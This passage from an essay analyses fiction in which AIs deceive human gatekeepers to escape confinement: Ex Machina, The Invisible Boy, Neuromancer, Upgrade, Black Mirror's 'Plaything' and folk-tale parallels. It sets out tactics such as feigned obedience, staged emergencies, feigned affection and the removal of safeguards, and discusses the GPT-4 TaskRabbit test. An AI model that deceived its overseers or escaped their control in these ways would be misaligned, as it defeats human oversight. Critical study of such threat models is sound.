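Garland described the film to NPR as a defence of AI whose anxiety is aimed at humans. He didn't intend it as a warning about AI, and he thought much of the public anxiety about AI was misplaced. He told Tangcay that Ava is the hero, a prisoner whose attempt to escape is "fair enough". "All I can say is I'm with Ava," he says in Scene Creek's *Alex Garland Talks Allegiances and A.I. in Ex Machina*. When Robinson pointed out that it is still a horror film, he answered that "the horror is with people".

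Garland's opinion doesn't settle what the film means, and he accepts that other people see Ava as the villain, but there is a strong argument on his side. Ava has few honest options. An earlier android repeatedly asked Nathan to let her out, and he refused. Ava can't contact anyone outside, and no law protects her. When the doors open and Nathan orders her back to her room, she asks whether he will ever let her out if she goes. He says yes, but nothing he has done gives her reason to believe him. If a kidnapped woman flirted with a guard to escape a man who was about to destroy her memory, few people would blame her for misleading the guard.

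Critics have compared Ex Machina to the old folk tale of Bluebeard, in which a rich man gives his new wife the keys to his house but forbids her one room, where she finds the bodies of his previous wives. SF Encyclopedia draws the parallel with the terminated androids that Caleb finds using Nathan's keycard, and argues that by this stage the film has become Ava's story. The review on Scraps from the Loft also mentions Bluebeard, and describes a damsel in distress who takes charge of her own liberation.

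In feminist readings of Ex Machina, Ava plays the grateful girl because it is the only role either man has offered her. Nathan builds female robots with bodies he can use for sex, and wipes or dismantles them when he wants a newer model. Ava gives her age as "one", but he has built her as a sexually attractive adult. Caleb is kinder, but he watches her on the cameras in her room and imagines a rescue that ends with her as his girlfriend.

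Viewers could easily object that Garland simply repeats a stereotype about women by having a beautiful robot seduce and betray a man. Nick Jones, reviewing the film in the journal *Science Fiction Film and Television*, accepts that it equates women with machines, but argues that it does so to criticise both the equation and the masculine culture that Nathan and Caleb represent. Garland, however, told Robinson that it is very easy to argue that Ava has no gender at all, and that people would call her "he" if someone moved her mind into a male body.

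Some of Nathan's cruelty may be an act. In an NPR interview, Garland wondered whether Nathan deliberately presents himself as predatory and threatening, and one of his worst moments is staged. On the security screens, Caleb sees him tear up Ava's drawing. Nathan later explains that he did this in full view partly to hide that he was planting a camera, and partly to give Ava an example of his cruelty to show Caleb. But Ava really is a captive, and Nathan does intend to wipe her. Nor did he stage the recordings of the earlier androids for Caleb, who had to steal a keycard to see them.

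The way Ava treats the other androids makes it even harder to see the film as a story of liberation. Kyoko stabs Nathan, which gives Ava the chance to kill him, but Ava leaves Kyoko on the floor with only a glance. She takes skin from the earlier androids and escapes without freeing anyone else.

Ava's treatment of Caleb is the hardest part to explain. He had planned to leave Nathan locked inside, so she does roughly the same to him. She may also fear that he will tell people what she is. But he took a serious risk for her, and nothing suggests that he meant her any harm. Garland's remark that she couldn't fully trust the men explains why she might leave without him, but hardly why she had to leave him trapped.

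Viewers on both sides can agree that Ava used Caleb, but they disagree about whether she was entitled to. Much of the answer depends on whether she is conscious, which Garland refuses to say. If she is, she had every right to escape Nathan, but what happens to Caleb still supports the warning.

### *Subservience* and *Atlas*

Two films from 2024 also link affection to an AI's freedom, but it isn't clear in either that the AI is pretending. In *Subservience*, a construction foreman, Nick, buys a household robot, Alice, when his wife Maggie goes into hospital with a heart condition. He resets Alice so she can watch *Casablanca* as if for the first time. Her behaviour then becomes unsettling, and the reset seems to have weakened whatever kept her under control.

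Nick resets Alice as a kindness, because he has grown fond of her, and the reset lifts her limits. She doesn't seem to tell him anything false to get it, so her release is closer to an accident than a deception. She deceives him only later, when she seduces him on the pretext of relieving his stress and when she secretly kills a colleague who has tried to blackmail him.

Alice's attachment to Nick also appears to be genuine. She tries to take Maggie's place in the family, and eventually wants Maggie's transplanted heart, in the hope that Nick will love her. She endangers his family because, in her own way, she loves him, unlike Ava, who is dangerous to Caleb because she may not love him.

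*Subservience* has a second release, on a much larger scale than Ava's. After an electric shock seems to destroy Alice, the manufacturer's staff connect her memory core to their main computer to examine it, evidently believing, wrongly, that this is safe. She revives and copies her altered code to the company's other robots. This would be a deceptive release if Alice had been playing dead, but she seems to have been switched off.

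In *Atlas*, the gatekeeper is Atlas Shepherd, the young daughter of the scientist who designed Harlan, a humanoid AI. She is close to Harlan and gives him unrestricted access to her mind through a neural link. He then kills her mother and leads a machine revolt that kills three million people. Atlas still blames herself when she joins a mission to capture him twenty-eight years later.

It is unclear whether Harlan deceived the young Atlas. His makers programmed him to protect humanity from danger, and he concluded that humans were a danger to themselves. If he had already decided this and befriended her to get the access he needed, he used feigned affection on someone even less able than Caleb to see through it. But he seems to have reached his conclusion only after the link, so the friendship may have been sincere when she opened her mind to him. In Murphy's account for RTÉ, Atlas plays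 no part in the release, and Harlan overwrites his own programming and then frees other AIs.

To survive as an adult, Atlas must again risk opening her mind to an AI. She has to link it to Smith, the AI in her armoured suit, and let him see her fears and insecurities. Smith turns out to be loyal, and together they defeat Harlan. Murphy finds the film's enthusiasm for merging people with machines unsettling. She suggests that people's everyday practical and emotional ties to AI could be a greater threat than a single rogue machine like Harlan, because they would be much harder to capture or destroy.

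## How feigned obedience and hidden plans free the machine, from folk tales to Black Mirror

Stories about strangers freeing dangerous captives are much older than computers. In Jacob and Wilhelm Grimm's *The Spirit in the Glass Bottle*, a woodcutter's son in a forest hears a muffled voice calling "Let me out". He digs among the roots of an oak, finds a bottle with something like a frog jumping in it, and pulls the cork. A spirit half as big as the tree rises and tells him that it must break the neck of anyone who releases it.

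The student pretends to doubt that such a huge creature was ever in such a small bottle. The spirit climbs back in to prove it, and he replaces the cork. The spirit begs again, this time promising to make him rich. He decides to risk it, and the spirit keeps its word, giving him a rag that heals wounds and turns iron into silver.

Folklorists class "The Fisherman and the Jinni", from the *One Thousand and One Nights*, as a version of the same tale. In Edward William Lane's translation, which appears in Hivemind's *The Story of the Fisherman*, a poor fisherman nets a brass bottle with the seal of Solomon on its stopper. The jinni inside comes out and lets him choose only how he will die. The fisherman gets him back into the bottle with the same trick.

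The fisherman first releases this jinni by accident, when he opens the bottle to see what is in it before selling it. The jinni says nothing until he is out, though it is easy to misremember him as a captive who begs a passer-by for help. He pleads "with a soft voice and humble manner" only after he is trapped again, and the fisherman calls him a liar. The fisherman later accepts the jinni's oath, lets him out a second time and profits from it.

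The Grimms' student comes closer to a deceptive release, because he hears a plea and chooses to answer it. The spirit doesn't lie to him, but it doesn't mention the penalty for freeing it. When he learns of the penalty, he replies that the spirit should have told him sooner, because he would have left it in the bottle. So by his own account, he opened the bottle because he wrongly thought it was safe. One could object that he assumed this on his own, though a cry for help does suggest that helping is safe. He could also have asked why the spirit was in the bottle. Once free, it tells him unprompted that it was shut in there as a punishment.

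The fisherman had less chance of learning what he was dealing with, because nothing on the outside of the bottle showed what the jinni inside intended. The jinni says that in his first century of captivity he vowed to make his rescuer rich, and that he later promised treasure and then three wishes. After hundreds of years without a rescuer, he decided to kill whoever freed him instead.

AI stories usually leave out the second trick, in which the human gets the captive back inside. Brewster never regains control of Skynet, and Caleb is still behind a locked door when *Ex Machina* ends. One reason is that a program, unlike a spirit, may have copied itself to many places. A superintelligence that fell for the student's trick would also be hard to take seriously. The Patheos blog post *Artificial Intelligence, the Golem, & the Genie* describes the genie as something that "cannot be put back in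 the bottle", although both of the old tales depend on somebody doing just that. The same post quotes Rabbi Eliezer Simcha Weiss, who points out that stories of the golem, a clay servant brought to life, always end with somebody destroying or dismantling it.

Despite this resemblance, the AI plot may not descend from the folk tales. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, called the machine the modern counterpart of the golem in 1964, so people who worked on computers knew such legends. But his comparison doesn't show where any novelist or screenwriter got a plot. Writers could easily have come up with this one independently, since anyone writing about a prisoner who can talk is likely to wonder whether somebody will let the prisoner out.

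### A trusted computer in *The Invisible Boy*

The MGM children's film *The Invisible Boy* (1957) is an early version of the spirit-in-a-bottle tale with a computer as the captive. The computer relies on *feigned obedience*, appearing useful and harmless while hiding its own plan. A spirit in a bottle has only its voice, but people consult a computer every day, and each good answer gives them another reason to trust it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for a similar danger, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to win.

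The film's nameless computer holds the sum of human knowledge in an underground laboratory, and only Dr Tom Merrinoe is authorised to operate it. According to TCM's *The Invisible Boy*, he assures visiting Pentagon officers that it cannot act independently. They ask it to check their fuel estimates for an experimental rocket, and when their figure differs from the computer's, they adjust the rocket to match the computer's. The Motion Pictures' *The Invisible Boy* (2015) explains that they assume the mistake was human, and suggests that the computer may have been deceiving them all with its advice.

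Merrinoe then asks the computer how to interest his ten-year-old son, Timmie, in mathematics. It says it can't reach a conclusion without direct contact with the boy, so Merrinoe leaves them alone together. The computer hypnotises Timmie. He goes home able to beat his father at chess, and he repairs Robby, a robot that the institute's scientists had given up on. But Robby is a dull playmate, because its basic directive forbids it to put Timmie in danger. Timmie takes Robby to the computer to have the directive changed. The computer changes it, and also makes Robby obey the computer instead of the boy.

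Timmie is the gatekeeper, although he lifts Robby's restraint, not the computer's. He thinks he is getting a more adventurous friend, but he is giving the computer a robot that can act for it. Fantasy Literature's *The Invisible Boy directed by Herman Hoffman* notes that neither he nor his father knows about the computer's secret agenda. A ten-year-old could hardly have discovered it, especially under hypnosis. This is not purely a case of deception, because the computer uses hypnosis to bypass Timmie's judgement as well as misleading him.

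The adults had more evidence. Eder observes in *The Invisible Boy (1957)* that Robby sometimes seems to follow two sets of orders, Timmie's and, more quietly, the computer's. Merrinoe had the best chance of discovering the deception, because the evidence was in his own laboratory and only he was authorised to operate the machine, but he had no reason to look while its answers were good. According to Conlan (2023), in *The Invisible Boy (Pan Productions, MGM, 1957)*, he eventually goes through the computer's punch cards and learns that it has overridden its limits seven times in 29 years. He blames changes in its design for giving it a true personality. The computer probably suggested those changes, in which case its makers had been loosening its restraints for years on its advice.

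The last restraint is a numerical code that only Merrinoe knows. In TCM's synopsis, the computer needs the code to access the military rocket, in which it plans to enter orbit and control the earth from there. According to Mana Pop's *The Invisible Boy*, the code will instead let it leave the building without setting off the explosives built into it. Either way, the computer tries to get the code from Merrinoe by threats rather than trickery. It gets Timmie aboard the rocket and threatens to have Robby torture him.

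This fails because Robby won't hurt the boy. TCM attributes his refusal to love, while Conlan attributes it to what remains of his original programming. The computer uses deception to gain helpers and threats to try to gain its freedom, but Merrinoe never frees it. When it later orders Robby to kill father and son, Robby destroys it instead.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *The Invisible Boy* calls the computer "probably the first such AI in movies", meaning the first fully aware, malign supercomputer, but it doesn't claim that the film invented the release plot. The entry also finds an implicit moral in the ending, that machines shaped like men are more trustworthy than machines shaped like machines. *Ex Machina* is a counterexample, because the human-shaped Ava deceives Caleb into helping her escape.

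### Hired help in *Neuromancer*

In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), an AI called Wintermute gets free mainly by hiring people who don't know what the job is for. The law in the novel allows AIs but forbids them to become more intelligent than a set limit. A police agency named after the computing pioneer Alan Turing enforces this law, and every AI is wired to a device that will destroy it if it tries to exceed the limit.

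Wintermute belongs to the Tessier-Ashpools, a rich and reclusive family who live in a villa in orbit. It wants to merge with the family's other AI, Neuromancer, which would create a mind far beyond the legal limit. The merger requires someone to speak a password to a terminal inside the villa. Wintermute is designed so that it can't know the password, so it needs a human to go there and either say it or persuade someone else to.

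Wintermute's recruiter is a former soldier called Armitage. He hires Molly, a professional fighter, and Case, a hacker whose previous employers damaged his nervous system so that he could no longer connect to cyberspace. Armitage pays surgeons to repair the damage and to plant sacs of toxin in Case's arteries. The toxin will undo the repair if Case doesn't finish the job in time. At first, neither Case nor Molly knows who is paying Armitage or why.

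Armitage is the most thoroughly deceived person in the book. He is really Corto, an officer whose mind collapsed after a disastrous military mission. Wintermute reached him through a computer in a psychiatric hospital and built the Armitage personality out of what was left. He couldn't have uncovered this by thinking about it, because Wintermute had made part of the mind he was thinking with. When Armitage's personality breaks down and Corto resurfaces, Wintermute kills him.

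Wintermute also gets an eight-year-old boy to leave a key in the villa, where Molly will need it years later, and then has him killed so that nobody else will find it.

Case and Molly find out what they are part of. They distrust Armitage from the start, have him investigated and trace the money to Wintermute well before they reach the villa. A recording of Case's dead mentor, which can still hold a conversation, guesses that the AI wants to remove the limits on its own intelligence. Finally, Turing agents arrest Case and tell him directly. One accuses him of not caring about his species and says that people have dreamed of pacts with demons for thousands of years but can only now make them. She compares his situation to a bargain with a demon, not to a spirit in a bottle, but Gibson clearly had some of the older stories in mind. Wintermute kills the agents, and Case goes on with the job.

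Case continues partly because of the toxin in his arteries and partly because Wintermute has given him back cyberspace, which he had missed so badly that he was more or less trying to get himself killed. He is also angry enough to want something to change. In the villa he admits to 3Jane, the member of the family who knows the password, that he has no idea what will happen if Wintermute wins. But he asks her what will ever change if it doesn't, and she says the password.

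3Jane understands what the password does, and Case isn't lying to her, so the final step is closer to honest persuasion, with some menace behind it, than to deception. By the strict definition, *Neuromancer* is not a story of deceptive release. It could qualify if the whole job counted as the release, since Wintermute could never have got its team to the villa if Case and Molly had refused to work without knowing their employer. But that reading gives too little weight to how much they know while they can still refuse.

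Wintermute doesn't rely much on feigned obedience, either. Its owners mostly ignore it, so it doesn't need to impress them. It hides its plan by dividing the work among people who each see only a part, a method that would work just as well for a human criminal.

The release is also less terrible than the Turing agents feared. The merged mind spreads through all of cyberspace, and when it appears to Case it tells him that things aren't different and that it has found another of its kind, far away among the stars. It seems to have little interest in people. Case had no way to predict this when he helped to free it.

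### A staged need in *Upgrade*

In Leigh Whannell's film *Upgrade* (2018), an AI arranges the injury that makes a man want it implanted in his body. Grey Trace is a mechanic who distrusts technology. He and his wife, Asha, deliver a restored car to Eron Keen, a young inventor, who shows them a new computer chip called STEM. On the way home, their self-driving car takes them to the wrong part of town and crashes. A gang kills Asha and shoots Grey in the neck, paralysing him. After Grey tries to kill himself, Eron offers to implant STEM in his spine so that he can move again.

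The implant works, and STEM soon starts talking to Grey inside his head. It seems to be an ideal servant. It finds a clue to the identity of one of the men in drone footage of the attack. When Grey goes to the man's house and starts losing a fight, STEM asks for permission to take over his body, wins the fight and gives him back control. It can't act on its own without his consent, but it is so polite that it seems to be holding back by choice.

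Eron discovers that Grey is hunting the gang and tries to shut STEM down remotely. STEM warns Grey that he will be paralysed again and sends him to a hacker, Jamie, who can remove its safeguards, called input guards. Grey reaches Jamie just in time, and once the guards are gone, STEM no longer needs Grey's permission.

At the end of the film, Grey learns that STEM had long controlled Eron and had arranged the ambush because it wanted a human body. An uninjured Grey would probably never have agreed to an implant. STEM gave him a disability that only it could relieve, a false emergency like the one in *Terminator 3*. As in *Terminator Genisys*, the AI arrives as a product.

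Grey is wrong about who caused his injury and about what STEM is trying to achieve, but he is right that the shutdown would paralyse him. So he might have wanted to keep the use of his legs even if he had known the truth, but it is hard to believe he would have removed the last controls from the thing that had his wife murdered. Assuming he would not have, *Upgrade* meets all four conditions.

It isn't clear why Eron tries to shut STEM down if it already controls him. He may be making one attempt to resist, or STEM may have ordered the shutdown to frighten Grey. Either way, the threat persuades Grey. Jamie, the other person who lifts the restraint, knows even less than Grey does about what is in his spine.

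Grey had almost no chance of finding out in time, because STEM was helping him investigate the murder it was responsible for. STEM analysed the evidence, suggested where to look and controlled the fights in which witnesses died. Eron knew the truth but was under STEM's control, and he had made Grey agree to keep the implant secret. Cortez, the detective on the case, was Grey's only independent source and the only person who might have helped him see the pattern. He avoided her because he was hiding the implant and the killings, both of which resulted from STEM's help.

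*Upgrade* has no second trick. Grey fights STEM for control of his body, but his mind gives way, and he wakes in what seems to be a hospital bed with Asha alive beside him. This is a dream in which STEM has shut away the man who freed it. In the real world, STEM kills Cortez and walks off in Grey's body. An animated television version of the Grimms' tale ends the same way, with the spirit tricking the boy into taking its place in the bottle.

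### A willing ally in "Plaything"

Unlike Grey and Timmie, Cameron Walker knows that he is working for a machine in "Plaything", a 2025 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. Charlie Brooker wrote the episode and David Slade directed it. In near-future London, the police arrest Cameron, a dishevelled older man, for shoplifting, and his DNA links him to a murder from the 1990s. Detective Chief Inspector Kano and a psychologist, Jen Minter, question him, and he seems happy to tell them the whole story.

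In the 1990s Cameron reviewed video games for a magazine. The designer Colin Ritman showed him *Thronglets*, a program full of small yellow creatures, and told him they were living things, not characters in a game. Cameron stole a copy. On LSD, he began to understand the creatures' singing as a language and became devoted to them. He bought them more computing power so they could grow. When his drug dealer, Lump, found the program and tortured and killed the creatures for fun, Cameron killed him. Over the following decades he kept expanding their hardware, and eventually he gave them a direct connection to his brain.

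Cameron asks for a pen and paper, supposedly to help the police identify the victim. He draws a complicated symbol and holds it up to the camera in the interview room. The camera is linked to the state's central computer, and the symbol is code that lets the creatures in. He stole from the shop to get arrested and reach that camera. The creatures then send a signal through electronic devices everywhere, and people collapse.

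Kano and Minter are wrong about why Cameron is there and what he is drawing, even though, unlike Grey, they have been given most of the facts. Cameron tells them that the creatures are alive, have grown far more intelligent and are connected to his head. His openness protects the plan because everything he says makes him sound mentally ill. To stop him, the police would have had to take an absurd story seriously enough to wonder what he might do with a pen. They could also have been safe without believing him if the camera had not been connected to such an important computer.

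The episode fits the definition awkwardly. The creatures are restrained because they can't get into the state's computer, but the police don't know they are guarding anything. When they give a prisoner a pen, they aren't deciding to free an AI, whereas Brewster knew he was lifting a restraint. As in *Genisys*, an ally deceives people on the machines' behalf, though Cameron's devotion appears to be his own.

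Cameron may have been deceived too. He believes the creatures will end human conflict and make people better, and he had been expanding their powers for decades before he met Kano. If the creatures led him to believe this and it is true, they persuaded him honestly. If it is false, he was their gatekeeper long before the police were, and he is a much clearer example than the police of someone deceived into releasing an AI.

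Cameron has very little to check his belief against. Nobody else in the episode understands the creatures, and he first understood them while on LSD. The creatures had also seen Lump at his worst, which might have given them a reason to help humanity or to get rid of it. The episode ends with Kano and Minter on the floor and Cameron smiling and holding out a hand to Kano. It doesn't reveal whether the people who collapsed are dead or about to wake up changed.

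## The steps these plots share and what drama asks of them

False emergencies, feigned affection and feigned obedience look very different on screen, but the plots that use them tend to go through the same six steps:

1. Something restrains the AI.
2. Somebody has a need that the AI can meet, or seems able to meet.
3. The AI causes a false belief in the gatekeeper.
4. The gatekeeper has to decide under pressure.
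5. The gatekeeper frees the AI.
6. The truth comes out too late to undo the release.

Of the five works in the table, *The Invisible Boy* and *Neuromancer* fit only in part.

| Work | Restraint | Need | False belief | Gatekeeper under pressure | Release | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Terminator 3* | No connection to the defence network | Stopping a computer virus | The virus and Skynet are separate | General Brewster, whose superior wants action | He connects Skynet | Soon afterwards, with Skynet already in command |
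| *Ex Machina* | A locked room | Company, and someone to rescue | Ava wants to be with Caleb (probably false) | Caleb, who learns that Nathan will erase her memory | He reprograms the locks | When she leaves him locked in |
| *The Invisible Boy* | Robby's safety directive, and a code only Merrinoe knows | A more adventurous playmate | The change will only make Robby more fun | Timmie, aged ten and under hypnosis | Timmie has the directive changed, but the computer never gets the code | In time for Robby to destroy the computer |
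| *Neuromancer* | A legal limit on intelligence, and a password | Case's return to cyberspace | A human is behind the job (Case soon learns otherwise) | Case, with toxin in his arteries, and 3Jane | 3Jane says the password | Well before the release |
| *Upgrade* | STEM needs Grey's permission to act | Being able to move again | STEM had no part in the attack on Grey | Grey, who is about to lose the use of his body again | Jamie removes the guards for him | At the end, when STEM no longer needs his consent |

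### Which steps are constant

Deceptive release by definition involves restraint, a false belief and a release, so finding them in these stories proves very little. The gatekeeper's need, the time pressure and the late discovery of the truth are more informative because a story could omit them. For example, a machine could fool a gatekeeper who wanted nothing from it, had a year to decide and learned the truth while he could still stop it.

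The gatekeeper's need appears in all five works. He can stay safe by not releasing the AI, so writers have to give him a reason to release it. STEM creates Grey's need, and Skynet may have created Brewster's, while the other machines exploit a need that already exists, such as Caleb's loneliness.

A gatekeeper has a better chance of discovering the deception when the machine has manufactured the need, because doing so leaves evidence. Someone who traced the virus or the ambush to its source would have found the machine. Caleb's loneliness was his own, so investigating it would not have taught him anything about Ava.

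In all five plots, someone is also under pressure, though the pressure ranges from imminent paralysis in *Upgrade* to a small boy's boredom in *The Invisible Boy*, where the AI relies mostly on hypnosis.

The late discovery is the least consistent step. Merrinoe learns what his computer is doing while it still lacks the code. In *Neuromancer*, Case knows who he is working for long before 3Jane says the password. The novel departs from the pattern at two steps because Case has no important false beliefs by the time of the release.

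Other works break the pattern at other steps. *Terminator Genisys* stops before the release. The police in "Plaything" feel no pressure to give up something they don't know they are guarding. The Grimms' tale adds a second trick that puts the captive back in the bottle.

### The gatekeeper

In each of the five works, one or two people decide whether to release the AI. Caleb, Timmie and Grey have hardly anyone to consult. Brewster has technicians under him and a superior, but he activates Skynet himself. His problem is haste, and he is the only gatekeeper in the five works whose superior overrules him.

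The isolation is often deliberate. Nathan chose Caleb partly because he was isolated, the computer in *The Invisible Boy* got Timmie alone, and Eron made Grey keep the implant secret. This made it hard for any of them to get a second opinion, which might have saved them.

None of these gatekeepers is stupid. Brewster, Caleb and Grey even start with roughly the right suspicion, then act against it. This is more frightening to watch than a fool's mistake because viewers can't tell themselves they would have known better.

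Christopher Noessel's *Untold AI* (2018), a series of blog posts comparing AI on screen with the concerns of AI researchers, gives a simple reason why clever people get fooled. Noessel calls it narcissism to think that people will always see through a machine. He points out that today's technology already fools people, who only have to "want to believe it or be busy thinking of anything else". Caleb wants to believe Ava, while Brewster is distracted by a virus.

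### How the stories divide the blame

The gatekeeper's share of the blame depends mostly on what he could have known. Case is most to blame, because he continues the job after the Turing police tell him what it is. Grey and Timmie bear little blame, because neither had much chance of learning the truth, though Grey chose to hide from the detective.

Institutions press for the AI's release in some of these stories and barely appear in others. In *Terminator 3*, the Chairman rightly asks whether Brewster will control Skynet, then accepts his yes, though nobody has tested it. The armed forces had built a system that could take over the missiles, and they relied on one general to refuse his own superior. If Skynet had no plan, most of the blame falls on the armed forces and Brewster.

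The company in *Ex Machina* is effectively one man, Nathan, who invented Ava, employs Caleb and designed the test. He also creates the pressure on purpose. Viewers who side with Ava can therefore blame him for nearly everything except what she does to Caleb.

*The Invisible Boy* treats Merrinoe's laboratory gently. The laboratory had probably been loosening the computer's restraints for years, but at the end of the film it is Timmie who nearly gets a spanking for ignoring his father's orders, and Robby steps in to stop it.

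In *Neuromancer* and *Upgrade*, the AI applies the pressure itself, using a toxin in the first and a threatened shutdown in the second. This leaves institutions with almost no role in the story. When a machine is this capable, audiences have less reason to ask who built it, who was supposed to supervise it, or why they didn't.

### What the form requires

A dramatist needs an opponent the audience can see and the hero can fight. About 74% of the AIs in Noessel's survey are robots. Skynet is software on millions of computers, so a robot, the T-X, does its fighting. The villain of *The Invisible Boy* is a room-sized computer, but the poster shows Robby the robot clutching the boy. Noessel agrees with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, that this focus on robots is misplaced, because the danger is an intelligence with the wrong goals, whatever body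 it has.

The drama also needs an opponent with a mind. Goode describes the classic rebellion films as a drama of two hostile consciousnesses facing each other, which he connects to the philosopher Hegel's account of master and slave. Deceptive-release plots reduce this conflict to a conversation between one machine and one person, which actors can perform.

Drama also works better when the decision fits into one scene. A general gives an order or an heiress says a password, and the audience knows when things went wrong. A committee that relaxed a rule a little every month for three years could do just as much damage, but no single meeting would make a climax. Noessel sees the same difficulty in stories about building AI, because the work is slow and repetitive, with "a lot of stops and starts and restarts", so films reduce it to a montage.

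The late discovery has to make sense in retrospect. The failing cash registers in *Terminator 3* and STEM's helpful detective work in *Upgrade* take on a different meaning on a second viewing. Writers usually achieve this by giving the machine a settled plan from the beginning, and viewers tend to see a plan even where it is uncertain, as with Skynet. If the machine's behaviour drifted for reasons nobody could identify, viewers would have fewer earlier events to reinterpret.

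These stories also favour lies that succeed, because the plot would end early if the gatekeeper saw through the lie at the start. Readers therefore can't use the stories to estimate how often such a lie would work, even if each one is plausible.

People reshape real events in the same way. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) examines a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television and in print. In his story, which made a *Daily Show* audience gasp, the language model GPT-4 got around a test meant to keep out bots by using a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. According to transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the experiment, researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human and given it the TaskRabbit account, a false name and a credit card. They also dealt with the worker on its behalf,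 and GPT-4 lost track of the task halfway through.

Harari's version leaves out the team, leaving only a scheming machine and a human dupe. Quanta Magazine's correction is about who came up with the plan, and it doesn't rule out that the worker was misled. But the missing details change what a listener should conclude, because a model that uses a false name when instructed to is a different problem from one that decides to use a false name on its own.

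### Noessel's comparison of screen AI with researchers' concerns

*Untold AI* began at a retreat in the Norwegian hotel where *Ex Machina* was shot. Noessel ran a workshop there for eight people on which AI stories should be told but weren't. He reasoned that science fiction influences what the public expects of AI, and therefore how people vote and behave at work. He continued alone after the workshop and published the results on his blog about interfaces in science fiction.

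He first assembled nearly 120 films and television programmes, including *Terminator 3*, *Ex Machina* and *The Invisible Boy*, from the workshop's list, Wikipedia and IMDb. He asked what each title implies people should do about AI now, and tagged it with one or more of 35 lessons, which he calls takeaways. He then collected manifestos on AI by research groups and others, and condensed their advice into a list of imperatives, such as making sure that people can correct or unplug an AI. Finally, he compared the two lists and looked at which items on each had no match on the other.

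Among the takeaways Noessel tags in screen science fiction, the most common is that AI will be a useful servant. "AI will deceive us" ranks fourth, "AI will seek liberation" ranks sixth, and the belief that AI will not be able to fool people ranks last. Deception and the desire for freedom are therefore both common on screen, but we can't tell from these tags how often stories combine them, because Noessel has no tag for a machine that deceives people in order to get free. His deception category also covers fake media and robots that pass as human.

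Noessel found that 22 of the researchers' imperatives appear in the screen stories he surveyed and 27 don't. The stories best cover what a good AI would be like, with 11 imperatives present and 7 missing. They cover how to build one poorly, with 2 present and 7 missing, and none of them takes up his final group, on giving the public an accurate picture of AI. After adding two more manifestos, one of which he helped to write, Noessel put the number of missing imperatives at 29 in *Untold AI video*, a page that collects the series.

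Several of the missing imperatives would have helped the gatekeepers in these plots. They include AI that can explain its reasoning and state how confident it is, methods for evaluating risk, and measurements that show when a system is becoming dangerous. Brewster had none of these, and if he had, the plot would have needed another way to start the war.

About a dozen takeaways had no match among the manifestos, and Noessel calls these pure fiction. These do not include deception or the desire for liberation. He uses "AGI will trick us into helping it escape" as his example of a warning worth taking seriously (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn and reason across many subjects as people do). He worries that audiences who know little about AI can't tell this warning from nonsense, such as the computer in *Electric Dreams* that comes to life after somebody spills champagne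 on it.

Elsewhere in the series Noessel objects that AI "isn't some genie waiting in a bottle to be released". His complaint is about machines that are evil for no reason, when a real system's goals would depend heavily on how people had made it. This doesn't rule out the plot, since a badly made machine could still trick someone into letting it out.

Noessel also ranked the titles. Each one gained a point for every takeaway that matched an imperative and lost five for spreading a myth, and he multiplied the total by the film's critical rating on the website Rotten Tomatoes. He put *Ex Machina* sixth, crediting it with illustrating the "AI Box Problem", the question of whether a confined AI could talk its way out. *The Terminator* came eighth, and *Terminator 3* missed the top ten. Because the score combines accuracy with critical approval, a low rank may only mean that critics disliked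 the film.

Noessel is open about the study's obvious limits. One person did the final tagging, which he calls "more of a craft than a science". He gave a single film the same weight as a television series that ran for years, and long franchises such as *Terminator* count several times. The manifestos date from 2018 or earlier, before chatbots built on large language models became widely used. *Untold AI* is good evidence that certain subjects rarely reach the screen, but much weaker evidence about exact proportions. A second person tagging the same films might well have produced a different ranking.

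### What the plots leave out

Most obviously, these plots leave out teams. Nathan builds Ava alone, and only Merrinoe may operate his computer. Records are also scarce, or somebody hides them. Merrinoe finds the truth in punch cards he could have read at any time, and Caleb has to steal a keycard to see Nathan's recordings. Either plot would have been much harder to write if the characters had a few colleagues and a shared log.

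The stories contain tests but seldom repeat them independently. Caleb questions Ava several times, and she learns more about him each time. Nobody brings in a second examiner she hasn't had a chance to study.

These plots also usually have one machine and one gatekeeper, such as Ava and Caleb, which leaves no room to show how copying an AI could help either side. Copying can make deception much more likely to succeed. Suppose a lie has only a 1% chance of fooling any one gatekeeper. If copies of the same AI try it on 100 people, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Noessel treats copying as a secondary concern because copies of a beneficial AI would do no harm, but this underrates its effect on deception. Copies can also help the defenders, since testers can try thousands of situations on one copy before anyone relies on another.

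These stories leave out gradual deployment for the same reason they leave out the committee. A company may release a system to a few customers, watch what happens and widen access over months, so that no single decision frees it. *Terminator Genisys* comes closest to showing this, with its product launch, but even there the plot depends on a countdown.

Written fiction has similar gaps. In *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, Jo Lindsay Walton looked mainly at short stories from roughly the past decade and found few that engage with machine learning, the method behind most current AI. In machine learning, developers choose data and a measure of success, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its score. Walton stresses that people make decisions throughout, although terms like "unsupervised learning" can suggest that the machine teaches itself.

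Walton also discusses a confusion between two kinds of opacity that bears on deceptive release. The reasons behind a machine-learning model's output can be hard to read because they lie in statistical patterns that don't translate into rules a person could follow. The robot narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021) is opaque only in the way a human being is, and she can explain herself well. Ava is similar in that she is hard to read because she may be keeping a secret, and the audience expects that the right question or glance would expose it. A real model might have no secret to find, and its developers could still be unable to say what it would do next.

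Walton's broader complaint is that uprising plots hide the harms AI already does, such as biased decisions, surveillance and damage to the environment, because these don't resemble a revolt. The same complaint applies to stories of deceptive release, though they at least include a human decision. Goode is more forgiving of dramatic stories. He argues that knowledge alone won't get the public to engage with a subject as abstract as the future of AI, and that people also need stories that catch their imagination. Both can be right, since a story can get people interested in AI and still leave them watching for the wrong harms.

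Some people have tried to widen the range. Stanford HAI's *Stories for the Future 2024* (2025) describes a day and a half at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, where 11 science-fiction filmmakers and AI researchers worked on new stories. The organisers wondered whether they could "break entrenched patterns", so they evidently thought the patterns had persisted after Noessel's study.

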